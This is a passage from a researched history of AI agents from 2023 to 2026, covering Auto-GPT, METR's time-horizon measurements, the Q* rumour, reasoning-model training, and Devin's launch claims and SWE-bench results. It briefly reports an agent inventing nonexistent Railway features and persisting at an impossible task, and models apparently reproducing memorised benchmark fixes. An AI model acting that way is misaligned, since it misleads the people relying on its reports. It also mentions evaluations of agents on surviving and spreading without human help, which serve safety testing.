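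The calculation overstates the chance of failure by assuming that agents never correct their errors. If an agent notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, a 5% error rate becomes a 1% rate of uncorrected errors, and the chance of finishing 50 steps is again 61%. The calculation may also understate the chance of failure, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Sequoia described agents repeating one task in a loop, or inventing a step and getting stuck on it.

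The loop was expensive too. In 2023 OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens for the text it sent to GPT-4 and 6 cents per 1,000 for the text GPT-4 wrote. Take 50 steps of 8,000 tokens each, 80% of them input:

- input: 6,400 tokens at 3 cents per 1,000 is 19.2 cents
- output: 1,600 tokens at 6 cents per 1,000 is 9.6 cents
- total: 28.8 cents a step, or $14.40 for 50 steps

Most of the cost comes from repeatedly sending the model the same background. If only 8% of runs succeed and the failed ones run to the end, each success costs about $187. Early users typically spent far less, because they gave the programs short jobs or used the cheaper GPT-3.5. One reported paying 10 cents for a market survey of waterproof shoes. Another paid about a dollar for an hour's work on the question "What is life?", which produced a summary of views from various disciplines. Still, Oren Etzioni, the founding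 chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate danger of these agents was an accidental bill.

### Measured performance

In November 2023, researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project published GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants. Each question has a short answer that a machine can check, but finding it takes several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. Level 1 questions need about five steps at most, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of steps.

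| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT's 0.4% at Level 2 is one question out of 245. GPT-4 alone, with no web access, did better at that level than AutoGPT, which ran the same model in a loop with a search engine. In the fourth row, a person picked suitable tools for each question, and GPT-4 got about twice as many Level 1 questions right as AutoGPT did. The tools helped when a person chose them, so GPT-4's weakness was in deciding what to do next. GAIA suggests that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly responsible, so a better scaffold might have scored somewhat higher.

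ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 before its release, got a similar result with its own scaffolds. The group was then part of the Alignment Research Center and is now the independent organisation METR. It built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and in 2023 gave them 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. These scaffolds were more careful than Richards's first version, and their builders' job was to find out what the models could do, so sloppy programming alone is unlikely to explain the failures.

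### The case for the loop

Most critics who could find no use for Auto-GPT in April 2023 still thought its design was sound. Tom's Hardware called the concept "solid" and expected the program to improve as GPT models did, since it only chained together GPT's answers. Latent Space identified planning as the missing ability. Microsoft's researchers had just singled it out as a notable weakness of GPT-4, so Latent Space thought reliable agents would probably have to wait for better models. It compared the agents of 2023 to the self-driving cars of 2015 and expected people to hand over control in stages during the following decade.

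The optimists were right on this point, and sooner than Latent Space expected, but the two original programs contributed little. Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023. By 2024, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, he had turned the experiment into the AutoGPT Platform, where users build reusable agents by arranging the steps of a workflow on screen. A person does most of the planning in such a system, so the product moved away from the idea that had made it famous. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024, according to the copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms. He reused the name for an experimental framework for agents that build themselves out of small functions.

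Devin, announced in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer, was the next agent to attract comparable attention. By 2025, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were doing useful work for large numbers of programmers. They use the same basic loop as Auto-GPT, in which the model proposes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output and proposes another.

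The main difference is in how developers train the models. GPT-4 had learned mostly from text and from human ratings of its answers, and Auto-GPT's prompt had to explain to it what a command was. Developers later extended reinforcement learning from problems with checkable answers to jobs with many steps, in which a model searches, edits files and runs tests. A model trained this way practices reading an error message and trying something else. Models also became able to handle hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so an agent could use far more of its own history. Agents still rely on a scaffold. AI Engineer's account of a February 2025 talk by the researcher Will Brown describes them as chains of model calls held together by prompts, tools and evaluations.

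In February 2025 OpenAI reported results for Deep Research, an agent it had trained by reinforcement learning to browse the web. It answered 67% of the GAIA benchmark's questions correctly on a single attempt, including 48% of those at Level 3, where AutoGPT had scored zero. The improvement came from people at OpenAI training a new model, not from an agent loop.

### How long a task an agent can finish

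METR has since developed a way to measure this progress from GPT-4 onward. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and at a larger share of shorter ones.

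GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November. METR estimated more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon had grown roughly 120-fold in just under three years, doubling about every five months.

The chain of steps partly explains how the increase could be so large. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, an agent finishes half of its jobs when they are about 14 steps long. At 99%, the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to nearly 700. Cutting the rate of uncorrected errors tenfold makes the feasible job about ten times as long, whether the model makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

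METR also ran models in Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around them, and found no clear improvement over its own plain scaffolds. This suggests that most of the growth in time horizon since 2023 came from the models.

An agent with a ten-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, and the tasks have clear instructions and a checkable score, so the figure does not mean that the agent can replace a person for ten hours of ordinary work. At an 80% success rate the horizon is much shorter, about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of an hour. The longest estimates are also the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6 the plausible range ran from several hours to several days, because the tasks behind METR's original measure had mostly taken people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even an expanded set as nearly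 saturated, so measuring stronger models this way will require longer tasks.

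## The Q* rumour at OpenAI, 2023

Unlike Auto-GPT, which anyone could download and run, Q* (pronounced "Q star") had not been seen by outsiders when it became news in November 2023, and OpenAI has published nothing under that name. According to press reports, it was an OpenAI research project that could solve school mathematics problems, and some staff thought it might lead to AGI. The reports appeared just after OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to take him back, so many readers concluded that Q* was the reason for his dismissal. People online soon guessed that OpenAI had found a way for a language model to teach itself to reason, as AlphaZero had taught itself chess.

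### What the reporters knew

On 16 November 2023 Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Four of the six directors signed the document dismissing him the same day, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The board announced the decision on 17 November and said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and late on 21 November the company agreed to reinstate him.

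Two news reports about Q* appeared the next evening. The more alarming was Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two unnamed people told Reuters that, before Altman's dismissal, several researchers had sent the board a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity. They described the letter as one of several grievances against Altman. One of them said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and the researchers who wrote the letter did not respond.

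The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before, and later called its own article "a tad more circumspect" than the Reuters one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, The Information also reported that two researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had built the model on earlier work by Sutskever, and that a demonstration had been circulating inside the company for weeks. The two news organisations agreed about the mathematics, but only Reuters reported the letter.

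OpenAI disputed part of the story that night. Reuters had reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told staff that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), a spokesperson said Murati had only told staff what the media reports were about. An unnamed person also told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. A few days later, the newsletter Platformer also reported, in *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, that the board had received no letter about Q*.

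Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that The Verge had one source for its denial while Reuters had two for its claim. Platformer's report strengthens the denial, although its sources were also unnamed and may have included The Verge's source. Both accounts could be partly right if some researchers wrote a letter that never formally reached the directors.

There is less doubt that the project existed. Two people familiar with it told The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to mathematics problems, but they doubted that it was an alarming breakthrough. When asked about Q* after his return to OpenAI, Altman declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak".

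### Why the board dismissed Altman

Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said on 20 November that the board did not act over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear was repeating what the directors had told him and reportedly could not get their reasons in writing. When Toner left the board at the end of the month, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She later complained that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

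The fullest evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of the sworn testimony Sutskever gave in October 2025. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Asked how long he had been considering Altman's removal, he answered, "At least a year." He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had therefore wanted Altman gone long before the weeks in which staff reportedly saw the Q* demonstration.

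Other witnesses gave similar reasons when the case came to trial in 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Murati, who had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Altman denied being dishonest.

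Safety was part of the dispute. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety-board review related to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced that month. During the crisis, Murati also texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". That suggests they cared about who would control such a system, but they could have worried about that without believing that OpenAI had already built one. The testimony doesn't rule out a letter from researchers, but it explains Altman's firing without one.

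### Why school mathematics mattered

Language models could already solve most school word problems before the Q* rumour. GPT-4 had scored 92% on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, when OpenAI released it in March 2023. If Q* excited or alarmed people who knew this, the reason was probably how it solved the problems and how its performance improved with more computing power.

Reuters gave the usual explanation for why success in mathematics matters. A language model predicts likely words, but a mathematical problem has one right answer, so solving it suggests better reasoning. Mathematics also matters because a program can check an answer with little computation, which gives developers a score to train against.

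OpenAI had already used such a score to improve a model's answers. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues there, who created GSM8K, had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the one most likely to be right. This helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. According to The Decoder, The Information also reported that Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give language models more time and computing power for each answer. School problems were an easy way to test whether extra computing could reliably improve answers, provided the same method also worked on harder problems.

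### Guesses from a name

Because OpenAI had explained nothing, outsiders tried to work out the method from its name. In reinforcement learning, Q*(*s*, *a*) is the standard symbol for the total reward a system can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts perfectly. In a simple case with no chance involved, it obeys the rule

Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there, and *γ* is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9 and a move earns nothing immediately but leads to a situation where the best action is worth 10, the move is worth 9. A method called Q-learning starts with rough guesses at these values and, after each move, shifts its guess for that move towards the right-hand side of the rule.

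In mathematics, the situation can be the solution so far, the action the next line, and the reward 1 for a correct final answer. If *γ* is 1, a line's value is the chance of getting the answer right after writing it.

The star suggested A*, a route-finding algorithm from 1968. A* adds the distance a route has covered to an estimate of the distance left, and always extends the route with the smallest total. It would extend a route that has covered 4 kilometres with an estimated 3 to go before one that has covered 2 with an estimated 6 to go. A program could search through partial solutions in a similar way and abandon those that look bad.

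In the *Complaint* (2024) that opened Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers wrote that GPT models produce text a piece at a time and cannot backtrack, and that A* had largely solved this problem in path-finding. They admitted that it was "not clear what Q* is", but alleged that the board had fired Altman partly because of a "breakthrough in realizing AGI". Musk had a legal reason to say so, since Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The evidence his lawyers cited about Q* was press coverage. Musk dropped the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court. After the trial in 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

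The self-improvement story came mainly from the comparison with AlphaZero, which the name GPT-Zero encouraged. If search found better solutions than the model's first attempt, a program could train the model on them and search again with the improved model. Older rumours added to the excitement. In September an anonymous account had posted that "AGI has been achieved internally", and Altman had repeated the line on Reddit before saying he was joking. Pixel Envy criticised Fast Company for relying on random internet posts in an article about the supposed breakthrough.

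### Scoring steps and searching over them

The better guesses drew on published research. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, suggested within days that Q* combined a search over lines of reasoning with a model that scored each step. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called most of the speculation nonsense and wrote that nearly every leading laboratory was working on planning.

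OpenAI had published the scoring part in May 2023. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues, including Sutskever, worked as follows:

1. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step to a line.
2. People marked the steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. The published collection has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the grader, to predict these marks.
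4. For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions. The grader estimated the chance that each step was correct, and a program multiplied these chances together and submitted the solution with the highest product.

If the grader gives the steps of one solution 98%, 95% and 97%, their product is about 90%. A solution with steps graded 99%, 40% and 99% has a product of only about 39%, even if its last line looks convincing.

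This method solved 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on whether final answers were right and 69.6% for a majority vote. The improvement depended on a great deal of human marking.

A program can also use such scores before a solution is finished. In *Tree of Thoughts*, also from May 2023, Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution begins with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Next, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. At each stage, the program asked GPT-4 to suggest moves and judge whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, then kept the five most promising positions. The program solved 74 of 100 hard puzzles, compared with 4 when GPT-4 wrote its reasoning straight through.

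Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of checking each step. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem in only 11% of attempts. With a perfect step checker and up to three tries at each step, the success rate rises to 92%, for about 12 steps of work. If a program could check only the final answer, the model would need about 23 full attempts, or 230 steps, to have the same chance of success.

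In practice, step checkers make mistakes, and a correct step may not help complete the proof. A proof written in ordinary English has no equivalent of the rules of Go, so another model has to judge each line, and a search may find lines that the model wrongly accepts. A language version of AlphaZero would have needed to solve this problem, and no report described a solution.

### From Strawberry to o1

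In July 2024 Reuters reported on Strawberry, an OpenAI project meant to plan ahead and solve problems in several steps. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) described it as the current version of Q*. Noah Goodman, a co-creator of the self-training method STaR, told Reuters that the project resembled STaR. The comparison revived the idea of a model raising its own intelligence.

OpenAI's leaders were describing their progress more modestly. Axios also covered a five-level scale they had shown staff that month, which ran from chatbots through "reasoners", agents and systems that aid invention to systems that can do the work of an organisation. They placed OpenAI's systems at the first level and "on the cusp" of the second.

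On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, which the press had been expecting under the name Strawberry. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but published few details. It did not explain how o1 was related to Q*, so the connection rests on press reports.

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a three-hour exam for strong American school students. It has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the answers exactly. The baseline was GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

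| Model | How it chose its answer | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | one attempt | 12% (1.8 of 15) |
| o1 | one attempt | 74% (11.1 of 15) |
| o1 | most common answer in 64 attempts | 83% (12.5 of 15) |
| o1 | attempt that a trained scoring model rated best, out of 1,000 | 93% (13.9 of 15) |

The last two rows use majority voting and a second model that picks among solutions, techniques that researchers had published by 2022. The largest gain, from 12% to 74%, came from training. These scores are for the full o1, which OpenAI released that December, and o1-preview scored lower.

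### Learning from right answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is easier to explain from DeepSeek's R1, because the company published its method in January 2025. In outline:

1. A program gives the model a problem whose answer is known, or code that must pass known tests.
2. The model writes a group of solutions, each with its full reasoning.
3. A checker gives each solution a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
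4. The training program makes the text of above-average solutions more probable and that of below-average ones less probable, then moves to other problems with the updated model.

In its simplest form, the change to the weights is proportional to

Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(*y*ᵢ)

where *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to solution *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward, and ∇ log *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that solution more probable. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Unlike STaR, which trains only on successes, this method also learns from failures.

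DeepSeek first applied the method to a model that had only learned to predict text, rewarding correct answers and a required layout. During training, the model's score on the same AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to stop partway through a solution, reconsider and try another approach. A model that writes one word at a time can't erase a mistake, but it can write that the last step was wrong and start again. Musk's lawyers thought this kind of backtracking would need something like A*.

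DeepSeek's researchers had also tried scoring individual steps and AlphaZero-style tree search. They reported that step scoring brought limited benefits for the extra computation it required and that tree search was hard to scale up. The most popular guesses about Q* may therefore have been wrong about the search but right about reinforcement learning, although OpenAI could have used a different approach.

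Reasoning models kept improving. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o1's successor, o3, had scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

The people who thought in 2023 that school mathematics was an important technical lead were right. Training on checkable answers contains a loop, because the improved model writes the solutions used in the next round, much as AlphaZero's improved network played the next games. But people supplied the problems, the checkers and the training algorithm, and the loop rewarded the model for correct answers, not for finding better ways to train models.

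The 2023 reports described less than that. The closest Reuters came to self-improvement was a passage about an "AI scientist" team, which OpenAI had formed by merging groups that worked on code and mathematics. One source said the team was exploring how to optimise existing models to reason better and eventually do scientific work. In that account, people were improving the models, which were not yet doing scientific work.

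## Devin and the demonstrations of autonomous software engineers, 2024

On 12 March 2024 Cognition, a startup founded four months earlier, introduced an agent called Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Outsiders had never seen Q*, but millions of people watched videos of Devin at work. It used the same basic loop as Auto-GPT, and users gave it requests through a chat window. Cognition gave it a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all on an isolated machine where its mistakes could do little harm.

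In the tweet announcing Devin, Cognition (2024) wrote that Devin had set a record on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, passed engineering interviews at leading AI companies, and "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers. According to Brevis Research's *Devin (Cognition AI)*, an unsigned profile of the company, the tweet had more than 31 million views by June 2026. Andrej Karpathy called it "an impressive demo".

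More videos accompanied the launch post by Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. In them, Devin read a blog post about a way of hiding messages in pictures and then made some. It also built and published a small website and fixed bugs in the code for a programming book. Few people could repeat these tests, because most could only join a waiting list. SiliconANGLE's *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024) reported that Devin made a simple Pong-style game and a website in under 20 minutes for a Bloomberg journalist with early access. The tweet did not name the companies whose interviews Devin had passed.

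### Software that writes software

Laboratories build AI systems largely by writing and running programs. A machine that could do all of a software engineer's work could therefore do it at an AI company, where it might work on its own successor. On the day Devin launched, an analyst told SiliconANGLE that software was now "essentially able to write itself".

That argument leaves out much of the work of AI development. Someone at an AI company also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and even an automated engineer would have to wait for those experiments and for training runs to finish.

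The launch post also suggested self-improvement more directly, with the heading "Devin can train and fine tune its own AI models". Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little more on new examples, usually for a particular job. Freethink's *Startup unveils "world's first" complete AI software engineer* said that Devin could "even train brand new AIs". New Atlas' *Next-gen AI software developer spawns and trains its own AIs* called the idea "freaky" and described the video. In it, Devin downloads a version of Llama, Meta's freely available language model, with 7 billion weights. It reads the setup instructions, reinstalls some broken packages, and starts a training run. A couple of hours later it has a fine-tuned model.

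Fine-tuning Llama was useful work that engineers often find tedious. But Meta had already done the expensive training, and researchers had written the fine-tuning program, which Devin found through a link in the request. Devin produced the fine-tuned Llama but did not use it to make its own decisions, so the run did not make Devin better at fine-tuning or anything else. The phrase "its own AI models" could mean either models Devin produced or models it ran on, and "its own code" in the tweet about Auto-GPT was ambiguous in the same way.

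### The SWE-bench score

Cognition's best evidence was the benchmark. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from popular open-source projects written in Python. Each task began as an "issue", a user's report of a bug or a missing feature, which a programmer later resolved. The test goes like this:

1. A program restores the project's code to its state just before the programmer's change.
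2. The AI system receives the code and the text of the issue, and edits the code.
3. A program runs tests that the AI system has not seen. The human programmer wrote some of them along with the original change, and at least one of those fails on the old code.
4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a task that required adding an option to the functions that load a project's sample datasets. Devin added it for several datasets but missed two, so it got no credit. In a task Devin solved, the issue recommended a faulty fix. Devin copied the fix, ran the code, saw an error and corrected it.

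Devin solved 79 of 570 SWE-bench tasks, or 13.86%. Cognition tested it on a random quarter of the benchmark to save time, and compared the result with two scores for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The fourth row of this table is for SWE-agent, a free program that a Princeton team, including some of SWE-bench's makers, released three weeks after Devin.

| System | What it received with the issue | What it could do | Solved |
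| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2, "unassisted" | files that a search program picked for similar wording | write one answer | 1.96% |
| Claude 2, "assisted" | the files that needed changing | write one answer | 4.80% |
| Devin | the whole code base | search, run code and revise for up to 45 minutes | 13.86% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | the whole code base | search, run code and revise | 12.29% |

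Scott Wu emphasised that the other models had been told which files to edit, whereas Devin had worked without help. This made the gap in scores look even more impressive, and New Atlas repeated the point. But Devin had a bigger advantage, because it could run the code and try again. It spent more than ten minutes on 72% of the tasks it solved. The comparison therefore mostly measured the benefit of letting a model test its work. Cognition acknowledged that neither of the Claude 2 scores was "strictly comparable", but the tweet and the launch post left this out.

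SWE-agent, which a university team built and published the code for, used a model that anyone could pay OpenAI to use and solved 12.29% of the full 2,294 tasks. New Atlas reported that GPT-4 had solved less than 2% when it answered in a single attempt, even when given the right files. Devin held the record for a few weeks, but its lead over SWE-agent was too small to mean much. With a sample of 570 tasks, luck alone could have put Devin's score anywhere between about 11% and 17%.

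### Faults in the tests

In a separate experiment, Cognition showed Devin the hidden SWE-bench tests for 100 tasks, and Devin's success rate rose to 23%. Cognition noticed that one of these tests passed only if the program printed an error message in exact words that nobody could have worked out from the issue. A solver that had not seen the tests therefore could not get a perfect score.

In August 2024 OpenAI reported that professional programmers had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. It discarded about two thirds of them, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests might reject a correct solution. The remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified, the version companies have mostly quoted since.

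Some tasks were also too easy to pass. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Reem Aleithan and colleagues checked the successful solutions from a later SWE-agent run. In about a third of them, the issue or its comments had given the solution away. In nearly another third, the tests were too weak to show whether the code was right. Without the faulty tasks, SWE-agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. Devin attempted the same kind of task, so some of its 79 successes were probably doubtful too.

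Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of the tasks in November 2025, and the company's Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April 2026. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting its results. In February 2026 it examined 138 tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce parts of the original human fixes from memory, so a model that passed a test requiring wording it had no way to know had probably seen the answer. The projects are public, and their code ends up in training data.

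Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project would accept. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, would have rejected about half of the passing AI solutions they reviewed. The rise from 14% to over 90% therefore somewhat overstates the progress. Agents have still improved greatly since 2024, and METR's measurements of time horizon, which use different tasks, show the same trend.

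### Carl Brown and the Upwork video

The Upwork video attracted the most attention and the strongest criticism. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer with 35 years of experience, reviewed it on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs.

80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the client's request. He wanted to use AI models from an online repository to detect road damage in pictures, and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance" (EC2 is Amazon's service for renting computers). Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which mentioned the models but not the instructions, and told it to figure out the rest.

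Devin therefore did a different job, getting the models running, processing some images and compiling a report. According to *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), Brown listed what the client needed, including which kind of computer to rent, how to install software that was four years out of date, and how to move the images onto the machine and the results off it. He also pointed out that a freelancer would have asked the client questions before starting, which Devin did not do.

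Much of the video shows Devin finding and fixing errors in files that Brown found were not in the client's repository. Devin had written them itself, though a viewer would naturally assume that the errors were in the client's code. Programmers often have to fix their own mistakes, and an agent has to be able to do the same, but here the work was unnecessary. Brown got the same results by setting up a suitable computer and running two commands.

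The job also took longer than the edited video suggested. prog.world's *Devin AI* noted that the first message on screen is from 15:24 and the last from 21:41, a little over six hours. Brown needed about half an hour. Devin may have spent some of the six hours waiting for a reply, and a company might let a machine work all afternoon if that saved an engineer 30 minutes, but viewers could not judge that trade-off without knowing the times.

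Cognition had also chosen a suitable job, since the words "road damage" are visible in the search box. Advertisers normally choose good examples, but this meant the video could not show how Devin would do on a typical job.

Brown objected most to the video's description, which said viewers could watch Devin "get paid for doing work". The video shows no payment, and Brown called the statement "just a lie", as quoted in Tangermann's *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*. He found Devin itself "kind of impressive" and wished Cognition had told the truth and taken "the win".

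Cognition seems not to have responded to the criticism. Brevis Research found no reply from the company in the long discussion of Brown's video on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The claim that Devin could do real Upwork jobs remained in the launch post.

### A month with Devin at Answer.AI

Cognition opened Devin to engineering teams in December 2024, at $500 a month. In January 2025 Answer.AI, a small research and development laboratory, published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, which lists every task its staff tried. Devin succeeded at 3 of the 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

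In one successful task, Devin copied data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services and told the user which menus to click to grant it access. The job took about an hour but only a few minutes of the user's time.

In a typical failure, a tester asked Devin to make an existing program warn users when their input conflicted with values in a database. The tester spent several hours working through Devin's attempts, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

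In one of the inconclusive cases, a tester asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service. Railway does not allow this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and made up Railway features. The staff did not count this as a failure, because the request was impossible, but a competent engineer would have told them so. Like the agents of 2023, Devin kept going after a mistake instead of questioning the plan.

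The staff were more troubled that they could not predict which tasks Devin would complete. It failed at some that resembled its early successes. If it had reliably handled one identifiable kind of task, a team could have given it only that kind and ignored its low overall success rate. Instead, the staff had to check everything it did, and they often spent more time trying to fix its work than they would have needed to do the task themselves.

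The test was small and informal. The staff picked jobs they happened to need, but even with a random sample of programming work, three successes in 20 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, programming tools that Answer.AI develops and that a language model would have seen less often in training than more popular ones. But the staff had given Devin documentation for them, and one tester said he had not had the same trouble with Cursor, a code editor in which a programmer directs the AI in small steps. The testers also judged the results themselves, sometimes generously. For example, they counted research on a chat bot as a success although some of the sample code was wrong.

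### Wrong claims and early ones

The claim about Upwork was wrong, at least for the job in the video. Devin did not produce what the client asked for, and nobody saw it get paid. Cognition may have had better examples, but it did not publish them.

Calling Devin "the first AI software engineer" was premature, because in 2024 it failed too often for a person to have kept the job. It failed six out of seven benchmark tasks and 14 of Answer.AI's 20. Two years later, *More Devins in More Places* named Citi, Mercedes-Benz, Goldman Sachs and the US Army among Cognition's customers. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $37 million in May 2025 to $492 million a year later. Some of that growth came from buying Windsurf, a code editor with its own customers, in July 2025. By the next funding round, annualized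 revenue was close to $900 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cognition Raises Over $2 Billion At $48 Billion Valuation*. Sales don't measure how often Devin succeeds, but companies of that size have alternatives and would be unlikely to spend so much on a tool that failed as often as Devin did in Answer.AI's tests.

Devin also contributed to a result that anyone can check. In September 2026 Eric Lu, a Cognition engineer, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number. RSA numbers are products of two large primes, published as challenges because a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering the primes. *New RSA number factored* called it the largest RSA number factored so far, and the previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Scientific American first wrote that Lu "seemingly did not make use of any AI", but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin. In an account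 published a few days after the announcement, Lu described a program for graphics processors that he developed and ran with Devin. PostQuantum.com reported that the agent had adapted existing open-source software. Lu chose the problem, and the record lasted 16 days, until Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Still, factoring RSA-260 was a long and difficult piece of engineering, well beyond anything in the 2024 videos.

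The claim that Devin could train AI models was true in the sense that it could fine-tune them, but the press took it to mean something larger. Cognition has since moved closer to that larger claim. It says it uses Devin "to build Devin itself", and Devin and the company's other AI tools write most of its code. Cognition also trains its own models. But when it rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the new version was twice as fast and did 12% better on Cognition's internal tests. That improvement came with a model that Anthropic had trained, and Devin could not have produced the same gain by working on its own scaffold.

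## Programs that rewrite their own code or do their own research, 2023 to 2025

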